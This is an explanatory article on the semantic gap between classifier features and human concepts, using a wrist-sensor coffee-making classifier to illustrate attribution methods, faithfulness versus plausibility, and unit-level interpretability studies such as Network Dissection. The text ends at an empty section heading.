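# The Semantic Gap Between Classifier Features and Human Concepts in Explanations

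## What is the semantic gap in explanations of classifiers?

The semantic gap is the mismatch between the terms a machine-learning model uses to compute and the terms people use to think about the same data. A model that sorts photographs works with pixel brightness, while a person looking at one sees a dog on a sofa. The mismatch becomes a practical problem when someone asks why the model gave a particular answer, because an accurate reply in the model's terms can mean nothing to them.

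A program that identifies a wearer's activity from a wrist sensor might label a one-minute recording "making coffee". To explain this label, one tool might return "gyroscope z-axis, seconds 12 to 16", and another "the wearer poured water". Almost anyone would prefer the answer about water, but whether it is the better explanation depends on what happened inside the program, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

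### The parts of the example

The program is a classifier, a trained model that assigns an input (here, a recording) to one of several classes, such as "making coffee", "making tea" or "washing up". The recording comes from an accelerometer, which measures acceleration, and a gyroscope, which measures orientation and the speed of turning. Both have three axes, according to *Deep Learning for Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2020), an overview of the field. Each axis supplies one channel, a single stream of numbers, so the wrist sensor has six channels. If it takes 50 readings a second per channel, the one-minute recording contains 18,000 numbers.

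Activity classifiers usually cut these streams into windows, short stretches of time that are each treated as one input. According to *Signature-Based Feature Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a common length is 128 values per channel, which is about two and a half seconds at 50 readings a second. The windows are cut at set times, regardless of what the wearer is doing. A walking step may start in one window and end in the next, and a four-second pour from a kettle will always span at least two. So even before any learning takes place, the windows do not line up with the wearer's actions.

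Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass the numbers through a series of layers. A latent unit is one number, or one filter, in a hidden layer between input and output, and its value for a given recording is its activation. Training determines what each unit responds to, and nobody names it. Pixels, the values of a channel in a window, and the activations of latent units are all low-level features, which are quantities the model computes with that have no everyday meaning on their own.

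A concept is a category or property that people can recognise and name, such as stripes, a beak or pouring water. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) lists desirable properties instead: an example of a concept should be meaningful on its own and mean much the same thing to different people, and examples of one concept should look alike and differ from examples of others. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) records several competing uses of the word. Some researchers use it for anything that natural language can describe, some for a meaningful region of an image, and others for a logical predicate whose meaning comes from its relations to other predicates.

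The answer "gyroscope z-axis, seconds 12 to 16" is a feature attribution. Attribution tools score each part of the input by its contribution to the decision, often drawing the scores as a heatmap, and here the tool has reported only the top-scoring part. The answer is also a post-hoc explanation, because the tool computed it after the classifier was trained. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model's design. A network might first detect whether the wearer opened a jar, poured water or stirred, and then use those results to classify the activity. "The wearer poured water" would then be a step in the computation.

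### From image search to explanations

The phrase "semantic gap" became established in image retrieval, which means searching a collection of pictures by what they show. In 2000 Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, reviewed some 200 publications and blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise the gap. They defined it as a "lack of coincidence" between what one can extract from visual data and what the same data mean to a user in a given situation. Users wanted pictures with a similar meaning, but databases could find only pictures with similar colours, textures or shapes. That may be enough to find a sunset, by looking for a large orange disc near the middle of the picture, but it doesn't work for lamps, which come in too many designs.

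Smeulders and colleagues distinguished the semantic gap from the sensory gap, which lies between an object in the world and the information in a recording of it. The distinction matters for the wrist sensor, which registers motion but not water. Tipping a full kettle may leave much the same trace as tipping an empty one. Where it does, it would be false to explain the classifier's output by saying that it detected water, however good the translation into human terms.

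Researchers later began to take image features from trained neural networks instead of designing them by hand. In image retrieval, this change began in 2014, according to Barz and Denzler (2020) in *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*. They tested the leading methods for finding another picture of the same object, such as a particular building, on a task that required some understanding of what the images showed. Much simpler general-purpose methods did better on that task.

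Retrieval researchers in 2000 mostly knew what their features measured, because people had designed them, as with the colour histogram. Deep networks learn their hidden features instead. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, argued that these networks are inscrutable exactly because we do not know what their hidden features denote. They treated the choice of vocabulary for an explanation as a problem in its own right, and ruled out single pixels as too low-level to mean anything to users.

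In *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) applied the older phrase to explanations. One way to justify a prediction is to show the user the most similar past cases. They wrote that this kind of evidence had long suffered from the semantic gap, because cases close together in the feature space were not necessarily relevant to the prediction. Deep networks had narrowed that gap but left a "meaning gap", in which the neighbours had the right label but still did not resemble the new case in ways that people would recognise. One of their datasets describes 476 molecules both by about 5,000 chemical measurements, such as the angles between bonds, and by how they smelled to 49 people, in terms such as musky, sour and burnt.

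The phrase "semantic gap" was first used in image retrieval, where the gap makes a search engine return the wrong pictures. When the phrase is applied to explanations, the failure is that users may be unable to say what a classifier responded to, even if it labels every recording correctly.

*Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for explaining activity-recognition classifiers, lists the semantic gap among five open challenges. Kundu, Chen and colleagues write that explanations often rest on channels, windows or latent activations, whereas human understanding requires higher-level concepts. Sensor data make this problem worse than images or text do, because people can inspect a photograph or a sentence directly. A heatmap over a photograph can highlight a visible ear, but a highlight on seconds 12 to 16 of a gyroscope trace marks only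 a section of a wavy line. Scores for channels, time windows or frequency components remain the most common kind of explanation in the field, although the review also describes a system that reasons through sub-activities such as opening a fridge and pouring water.

Kundu and colleagues call bridging the gap essential for user trust, particularly in healthcare and assistive applications. This use of the phrase is too broad. An explanation in everyday words may well raise trust, but it can do so without being true of the classifier or helping anyone predict what it will do.

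### Three questions in one phrase

One test of an explanation is whether it uses human terms, as in "the wearer poured water" rather than "gyroscope z-axis, seconds 12 to 16". Anyone can apply this test without access to the classifier, so passing it tells us little about the classifier. A tool would pass even if it printed "the wearer poured water" under every recording.

Whether the model itself represents the human concept is a question about the classifier's insides. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, put it mathematically. They treat the state of a model as a vector space $E_m$, whose basis vectors correspond to input features and activations. People work in a different space $E_h$, whose vectors correspond to an unknown set of human-interpretable concepts. An interpretation is then a function

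$$g : E_m \to E_h$$

In the example, $g$ would map some pattern of activations to "pouring water", but defining $g$ does not guarantee that a suitable pattern exists. The closest match in the network might be a unit that responds to every slow twist of the wrist, including turning a key, in which case "pouring water" is the wrong name for it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that $g$ may fail to explain parts of $E_m$ and will never cover all the concepts in $E_h$.

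According to *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a paper on explaining vision models, the information encoded in intermediate layers rarely aligns with features such as "pointy ears", even in tasks where those features are meaningful. The paper also uses the word "concept" for whatever information activates a unit, whether or not a person could recognise it. Every network has concepts by that definition, so the claim that "the model has learned concepts" does not show that people would recognise them. *CHiQPM* (2025), which presents an image classifier built for interpretability, warns of a "conceptual gap" because the model's features may capture things that people have never noticed or named.

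Even if the classifier does detect pouring and the explanation correctly reports it, a reader may not be able to predict the classifier's output. Making tea also involves pouring, so someone who has read "the wearer poured water" still cannot tell whether a recording of tea-making would be labelled "making coffee", or what other features that label depends on. Weld and Bansal propose that a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the output. Forward simulation, in which a person uses explanations to help predict the model's decision on new inputs, is more demanding, because someone who can predict the output can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold. A person can pass such tests without an explanation in everyday words. An engineer who knows that the z-axis runs along the forearm, and so records twisting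 of the wrist, might predict the classifier better from "gyroscope z-axis, seconds 12 to 16" than from the sentence about water.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many papers on text classifiers conflated the two, and asked researchers to say which one they were measuring. They give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people, which learns to produce sentences that sound like reasons but may not be the classifier's reasons. Understanding belongs to the reader, and is the extent to which they can predict what the model will do. It is close to what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language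 Models with Varied Explanations*, calls utility, which more broadly covers any goal that an explanation helps a user reach.

The coffee recording shows how one of these properties can hold without another. Suppose the developers have established that the classifier responds to any firm twist of the wrist. In this recording the twist came between seconds 12 and 16, when the wearer unscrewed the lid of a coffee jar. The pouring came at second 40 and had no effect on the label.

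| Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? | Does a lay reader understand the classifier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Gyroscope z-axis, seconds 12 to 16" | Yes | No | No. The reader cannot tell which movements would produce the label. |
| "The wearer poured water" | No | Yes | No. The reader expects pouring to matter. |
| "The wrist twisted, and any firm twist would have done" | Yes | Hardly, as a reason for "making coffee" | Largely. The reader can foresee that opening a jam jar will also count as making coffee. |

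The sentence about water is false about the classifier, but this is hard to notice because it is true about the wearer. It might even pass a careless test, since a person who believes it will predict the classifier's labels well as long as everyone who opens the coffee jar also pours water. The predictions fail only when somebody opens a jam jar, or makes coffee from a tin that was already open.

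Jacovi and Goldberg make a related point with an imaginary tool that highlights random content words in a text when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the tool get better at deciding when to rely on the classifier, because the highlights look more sensible when the answer is correct. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer, so better performance by users cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish this either, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

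Plausibility without faithfulness is probably the most dangerous of these combinations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. The wrist sensor is a milder case. A carer who reads "the wearer poured water" has no reason to suspect that the classifier would mistake handling a jam jar for a coffee break.

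No explanation that people can follow is perfectly faithful either. A complete trace of a network with millions of units would be far too complex to understand, and Weld and Bansal point out that any simplification loses some accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful at all. They hold built-in explanations to the same standard and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verification. For example, a network could have learned to activate a component labelled "pour water" in response to jar lids.

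## What does an importance score over channels, windows or pixels leave out?

The answer "gyroscope z-axis, seconds 12 to 16" identifies a place in the recording. Feature attribution methods find such places in quite different ways, but all return one number for each piece of the input. Even when that number correctly measures how much a piece contributed, it leaves out what the classifier responded to within the piece, how the piece combined with others, and how any of this relates to making coffee.

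### How four methods compute their scores

LIME explains one decision by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), cut a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and made many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. For a wrist recording, the pieces could be half-second stretches of each channel. The classifier $f$ processes every copy $z$, and LIME fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, which records the pieces that survived in that copy. The fit minimises

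$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original input $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly copies lose influence as they grow less like the original. A cap on the number of pieces with a non-zero weight keeps the result short. The score of a piece is its weight in $g$, which is roughly how far the output falls when that piece disappears, for inputs close to this one.

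Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) puts it. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the classifier's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Feature $i$ then receives

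$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature $i$ is added. A score of 0.2 means that, by this method, the feature raised the prediction 0.2 above the average. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so in practice SHAP estimates the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), SHAP's general-purpose estimate assumes that the features are independent.

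Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), require access to the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a flat signal. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

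$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the recording and the baseline, so each score is a share of that difference. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that about 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral to within 5%, but treats the choice of baseline as an open research question.

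*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks, whose filters slide across an image or signal. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid that shows how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM usually takes the maps from the last convolutional layer and computes

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

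Here $f^c$ is the score for class $c$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of map $k$ on the class score. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. A high value at a position means that filters that raise the class score were active around it. The result is coarse because the last layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels.

### Two channels with half the credit each

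Imagine a classifier that outputs 1 for "making coffee" if channel A or channel B passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The channels are correlated, as the axes of a wrist sensor often are, and in this recording both pass. Treat an absent channel as one that stays below the threshold. If A arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B arrives first, A adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

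$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5$$

and B's score is also 0.5. Now change the rule so that both channels must pass. Whichever channel arrives first adds nothing, and the later arrival adds 1, so each channel again gets 0.5.

| Channels present | Output of "A or B" | Output of "A and B" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley score of each channel** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

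If sensor A fails, the "or" classifier will still give this recording the same label, but the "and" classifier will never output "making coffee" again. Someone who has seen only the scores cannot tell which will happen, yet Weld and Bansal consider a model intelligible only if a person can predict the effect of such a change.

Integrated gradients give the same result. Smooth versions of the "or" and "and" rules are $a+b-ab$ and $ab$, and a path from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) assigns 0.5 to each channel under both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that it does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network. LIME also gives each channel a weight of 0.5 for both classifiers if all four combinations count equally. If its kernel gives the copy with both channels off almost no influence, the two classifiers get different weights, but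 those for the "or" rule fall towards zero, as if neither channel mattered.

The missing interaction between A and B can be computed as $v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$, which is −1 for the "or" classifier and +1 for the "and" classifier. An extension called Tree SHAP estimates interaction terms for models built from decision trees. This helps when there are only a few features, but the 18,000 numbers in the one-minute wrist recording form about 162 million pairs, and pairs do not cover rules that involve three or more readings.

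Correlation between channels causes a separate difficulty. If A and B always move together, the row "A only" describes an input that no wearer could produce, so part of each score depends on how the classifier treats impossible recordings. The software could instead fill in the absent channel with the values that normally accompany the present one, but then a channel can receive credit even if the classifier ignores it. If the classifier reads only A, for example, A can still be inferred from B, so each channel gets 0.5. A user who sees two equal bars needs to know which method the software uses before concluding that the classifier uses both channels.

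### What the marked stretch leaves open

An attribution method can correctly pick out seconds 12 to 16 of the z-axis without showing what the classifier responded to there. It might have been the average speed of rotation, the height of a single peak, a tremor of several cycles per second, or a twist followed by stillness. Classifiers that relied on these different features would behave differently the next time someone opened a jar slowly or with a shaking hand, yet the highlighted stretch could look the same for all of them. Order is especially easy to miss, because the method could highlight both a twist and a pour whether the classifier requires the twist first or accepts them in either order.

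Grad-CAM loses information when it sums the network's feature maps into a single curve. One filter may respond to fast oscillation and another to a slow rise, but the curve no longer shows which filter was active. Integrated gradients includes the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ in each score, so with a flat baseline at zero, any reading of zero gets a score of zero. A classifier that recognises lying down by the absence of movement will therefore appear to ignore the still channels it relies on.

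The activity-recognition cases that Kundu and colleagues collected show how much of the interpretation readers have to supply. In one, Hussain and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that used EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. For a recording correctly labelled "working", features from the gamma band, a range of fast oscillations, received weights of up to 36%, while beta-band features from the centre of the scalp counted against the label. Kundu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on brain patterns linked to demanding motor tasks, and write that the explanation fits known neurophysiology. They may be right, but tense muscles in the scalp and neck also add gamma power, and people tense their muscles when they work. The weight would be the same whether that power came from the brain or from muscles.

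Hussain and colleagues also reported that the large number of features and the strong correlations between EEG channels made the explanations less stable. Bijalwan and colleagues found a similar problem with motion sensors. Their system distinguished seven activities with a mean accuracy of about 98.7%, and LIME consistently ranked orientation angles and time as influential, but correlated features and noise handling could make the importance patterns vary between recordings. Some of this variation may come from LIME itself, since *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME's sampling and fitting introduce uncertainty. The high rank of time is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect how an activity unfolds or only the order in which volunteers performed the activities.

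In another study in the review, SHAP showed that "features 0–4" dominated the predictions of a neural network trained on smartphone data, with strong interactions among some of them. This finding describes the classifier, but nobody could act on it without looking up what the five features are. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many post-hoc explanations are too incomplete to convey which variables a model uses or how it processes them.

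Importance scores can still be useful. Tempel and colleagues disturbed the body joints that SHAP had marked as important in a skeleton-based classifier, and found that the model was sensitive to them. Benos and colleagues used SHAP on a system for people working alongside agricultural robots, and found that magnetometers on the torso contributed most. A ranking of channels is the right kind of explanation for deciding where to place sensors.

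### When the input already has a meaning

In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) defend feature attribution for some kinds of data but reject it for others, at least without further checks. In a table of medical records, a systolic blood pressure of 180 means something to a clinician whatever the other columns contain. If an explanation attributes most of a risk prediction to blood pressure, the clinician knows what that feature means and can object, for instance because a drug has temporarily raised the reading. A single pixel has no such meaning, since only a pattern of many pixels can show a dog's head, and a heatmap does not establish that the classifier groups those pixels as the viewer does.

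A pair of heatmaps published by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin illustrates how importance scores can mislead. One shows the evidence that a photograph contains a Siberian husky and highlights the dog's face and paw, which seems sensible. The other shows the evidence that the same photograph contains a transverse flute, and it looks almost identical. Anyone who saw only the husky heatmap would probably conclude that the network had learned what a husky's face looks like.

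The distinction is useful but limited, even for tables. A user who knows what blood pressure is still doesn't know whether the model would have reacted to a reading of 170, or whether it reacted only because the patient also had poor kidney function. Cinà and colleagues accept that combinations of columns raise the same problem as combinations of pixels, and claim only that a user can tell what the importance belongs to. (Cinà was affiliated with Pacmed, whose hospital software displays such scores and is the paper's example.) A table also doesn't guarantee that its columns mean something to the user, as "features 0–4" shows. In a preprint of the paper, Cinà and colleagues place time series between tables and images, because single values may have a defined meaning while their development over time is harder to grasp. For example, each gyroscope reading from a wrist sensor is a speed of rotation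 in known units, but no single reading means "opening a jar".

### How readers fill the gap, and how to check them

When a heatmap does not make clear what the classifier responded to, people tend to supply the explanation they already expected. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a belief and neglect evidence against it. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from scans. The heatmaps highlight fat in the liver. The clinician recognises fatty liver as a metabolic condition, assumes the model does too, and trusts the model more. The model may instead have responded to brightness or texture in that part of the scan. Direct evidence of the bias in this setting is still limited, though the paper cites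 two research projects, one on risk assessment and one on real estate, that found it when people worked with predictions accompanied by explanations.

Their remedy is to turn the reader's impression into a hypothesis, $\theta$, and test it on many inputs. Suppose that a heatmap $e_c$ on a photograph of a dog seems to highlight the tail. An earlier version of the paper by Cinà and colleagues compares two sets of photographs. $X^\epsilon$ contains those whose heatmaps lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of $e_c$, and $X^\theta$ contains those that satisfy the hypothesis. There is a "semantic match" to the extent that the sets coincide, which two probabilities measure:

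$$q_1=P(x\in X^\theta\mid x\in X^\epsilon), \qquad q_2=P(x\in X^\epsilon\mid x\in X^\theta)$$

If similar heatmaps often appear on pictures without tails, $q_1$ is low. If pictures with tails often produce quite different heatmaps, $q_2$ is low.

The later version states hypotheses in the form "if A, then B". For a model that judges whether a road scene is dangerous, A might be that the image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and B that at least 80% of the total contribution falls on the crossing. Two measures replace the cut-off $\epsilon$. The first is the median distance between the heatmaps and a reference heatmap that satisfies the hypothesis. This distance is small if the model's explanations are consistent. The second is the AUC, which here is the probability that the heatmap of a random input that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference than the heatmap of a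 random input that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Cinà and colleagues tried the test with SHAP scores on four datasets. On an artificial table in which one column reversed the effect of another, the AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was a rather large 0.20. A third column, irrelevant to the hypothesis, had inflated the distances. Leaving it out reduced the median to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. The result therefore depends on how the tester defines a similar explanation, which takes some care.

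The experiment on text is the most convincing because the correct result was known in advance. One question-answering model was trained on passages in which the answer was always in the first sentence, and another on passages with answers spread throughout. The test distinguished the two models. The biased model's explanations clustered around a pattern in which the first sentence supplied about half of the total contribution, while the other model's explanations varied much more.

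In an image experiment, a network judged whether a red shape was big or small relative to the other shapes in the picture, and it was right 91.5% of the time. When tested, most heatmaps placed little of the total contribution on the red shape, and even the red, largest and smallest shapes together tended to receive less than half. According to the earlier version of the paper, looking at some of the heatmaps had instead suggested that the network was considering the right shapes. A network trained to detect vehicles did concentrate on the objects in photographs of vehicles and mammals.

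Cinà and colleagues overstate their results for the shapes when they say these "prove" that the network relied on spurious correlations. Their reason is that only those three shapes determine the correct label, but a network has to look at every shape to find out which is largest. Even with a perfect classifier, the second-largest shape would get some Shapley credit, because it becomes the largest one visible whenever the largest is hidden. They also added up the absolute scores of all pixels, so small errors across a big background could add up to a considerable share of the total. They acknowledge that the procedure assumes the attributions are reasonably faithful, and that they tried only SHAP.

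In the image and text experiments, every hypothesis was about how much of the contribution fell on some object or sentence. A network could pass the dog's-tail test perfectly while responding to any thin, curved outline, as long as the test photographs contained no others. The test can refute a reading of a heatmap, but a pass supports the reading only against the alternatives that the dataset includes. For sensor data, the test also requires somebody to first annotate when the wearer opened a jar or poured water.

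### Scoring larger pieces

The smallest fix is to keep the scores but attach them to units that people can recognise. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, did this from the start by scoring superpixels. To test whether its explanations helped people spot a bad classifier, they trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it.

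That is a large change, even if some of it may have come from a second look at the same pictures. A later section covers the harder test of whether heatmaps help people predict decisions. The superpixels worked because people could recognise a plausible cause at a glance, but they did not show whether the classifier needed snow. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as predicting "wolf" when there is snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, so someone who took "snow" literally would wrongly expect it not to label a husky on pale sand "wolf". They also point out that superpixels cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible, because the tone covers the whole image.

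Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, tried to make the choice of unit more flexible. In their view, a pixel heatmap leaves a heavy "interpretive burden" on its users, who must work out for themselves which visible properties the coloured pixels belong to. Their method uses an auto-encoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They attach the rebuilding half to the front of the classifier, add back the detail lost in compression, and trace relevance from the decision through the classifier to each number in the code. Unlike LIME, the method does not replace the classifier with a simpler model. The numbers in the code can stand for image segments, segments nested inside larger ones, or factors such as size and colour that a network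 has learned to separate.

Learned factors could in principle capture the sepia tone that superpixels miss, but they come without names, so a person still has to interpret each one by varying it and judging what changes in the picture. The units also come from a process independent of the classifier. Apicella and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps the vocabulary of the explanation separate from the model, but it also means that a segment can contain a whole ear when the classifier responded only to the edge between the ear and the sky. They included quantitative tests, but their observation that the selected segments seem relevant to the classes relies on the kind of visual judgement that misled viewers of the husky.

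Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) redraw a signal's curve with a few straight lines in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*. One of their algorithms, Ramer-Douglas-Peucker, draws a line between the first and last points, finds the point farthest from it, and splits the curve there if the distance exceeds a limit. It then repeats this on both parts. They judge the result by its complexity, the fraction of the original points it keeps, and its loyalty, the proportion of simplified curves to which the classifier gives the same label as the originals.

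Across 28 datasets of short, single-channel series, the best algorithm needed an average of 12% of the points to reach 80% loyalty and 22% to reach 95%. The share varied widely between datasets. In one, two straight lines could replace curves of 150 points at 95% loyalty, while in another Ramer-Douglas-Peucker needed 138 lines for curves of 176 points. The method did best on seasonal series with little irregular fluctuation. A wrist recording of someone making coffee has six channels and is unlikely to be so regular.

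The simplified curve directly shows level, slope and order, which importance scores leave out. If simplification removes a tremor and the label stays the same, the tremor was not necessary for that label. But the simplified curve does not identify which line mattered, and the classifier might give it the same label as the original for a different reason. Marti-Perez and colleagues conclude that simplified curves are much better for interpretability than raw ones, but their only test with a reader used a language model, GPT-4.1. It reproduced the classifiers' labels best, with an average accuracy of 82%, when the curves kept about 39% of their points. A person looking at the simplified wrist recording would see a steep rise and fall at second 12, but would still have to work out that someone was unscrewing a lid.

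## Why do single units in a network rarely match one human category?

Importance scores mark places in the input. We can also find out what a classifier responded to by examining what makes each of its latent units active. If a unit in the coffee classifier were active exactly when the wearer unscrewed a lid, an explanation could simply report that unit's activation. Researchers have found units that match a human category almost this closely, mostly in image networks, but ordinary training does not require such units.

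Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss. For a classifier this is usually

$$L=-\log p_y(x)$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$ for the input $x$. Hidden units affect the loss only through this probability. A network with one unit for lids and another for kettles has the same loss as one that spreads both over forty units, so long as their outputs agree. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give this as the reason why information about a concept can be scattered across many units: nobody trained the network to express concepts purely through single ones.

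Later layers do not need nameable units either. A unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations, $w\cdot h$. Let $Q$ be a rotation of the activation space, which turns each unit into a mixture of all the old ones but preserves lengths and angles. Then

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh)=w\cdot h$$

so a next layer with rotated weights computes exactly what it did before. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked that training can find such weights. They took AlexNet, an early image network, trained it to recognise 365 types of scene, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the rest from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% on the original activations and 51.7% on randomly rotated ones.

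Many layers apply a function such as ReLU to each unit separately, so rotating the activations before that step would change the result. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes the properties a network represents more likely to line up with single units but does not guarantee it. How often they line up therefore has to be measured.

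### Matching units to labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for units that match a human category. They merged five image collections into a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts across scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a single pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

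The method runs every image through the network and records the feature map of each convolutional unit $k$. It then finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. After enlarging the map to the size of the image, it keeps the region $M_k(x)$ where the activation reaches the threshold, and compares this with the region $L_c(x)$ that people labelled as concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the dataset:

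$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

That threshold is low. When the two regions are equally large, a unit can pass with less than 8% of its region on the concept. A strict threshold would be unfair, though, because the maps are too coarse to trace outlines. In a later network, a unit with a score of 0.09 for "airplane" could separate airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The threshold also disadvantages very common concepts. A unit marks only 0.5% of positions, so its score for a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels cannot exceed 0.04, even if every position it marks has that colour.

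To check the labels, the researchers used descriptions that people had written after looking at the image patches that activated each AlexNet unit most. Other raters judged whether these descriptions fitted, and then whether the automatic labels did. Zhou and colleagues broke the results down by layer:

| Layer | Units | Units with a valid human description | Colour or texture | Object, part or scene | Automatic label also accepted |
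| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

The percentages refer to the units with a valid description, and the few units missing from the middle columns responded to materials. Colours and textures are most common in the early layers, and objects in the late layers. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found the same trend in VGG-16, a deeper scene classifier. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28, 25, 9 and 8. These figures count distinct concepts, and several units often matched the same one, such as "airplane".

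By a loose standard, matches are common. People could describe three quarters of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but a description only had to fit most of the 15 images that raters saw, all chosen because they activated the unit strongly. Neither test requires a unit to stay inactive for images outside the category. Among the units that passed in another network, GoogLeNet, one responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets.

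Even when a unit closely matches a human category, that category may be the wrong label for what it detects. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. Of the 117 units whose labels changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. The white dog unit may always have responded to something pale and streaky, for which "dog" was the nearest label in a network trained on objects.

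### Rotating the activation space

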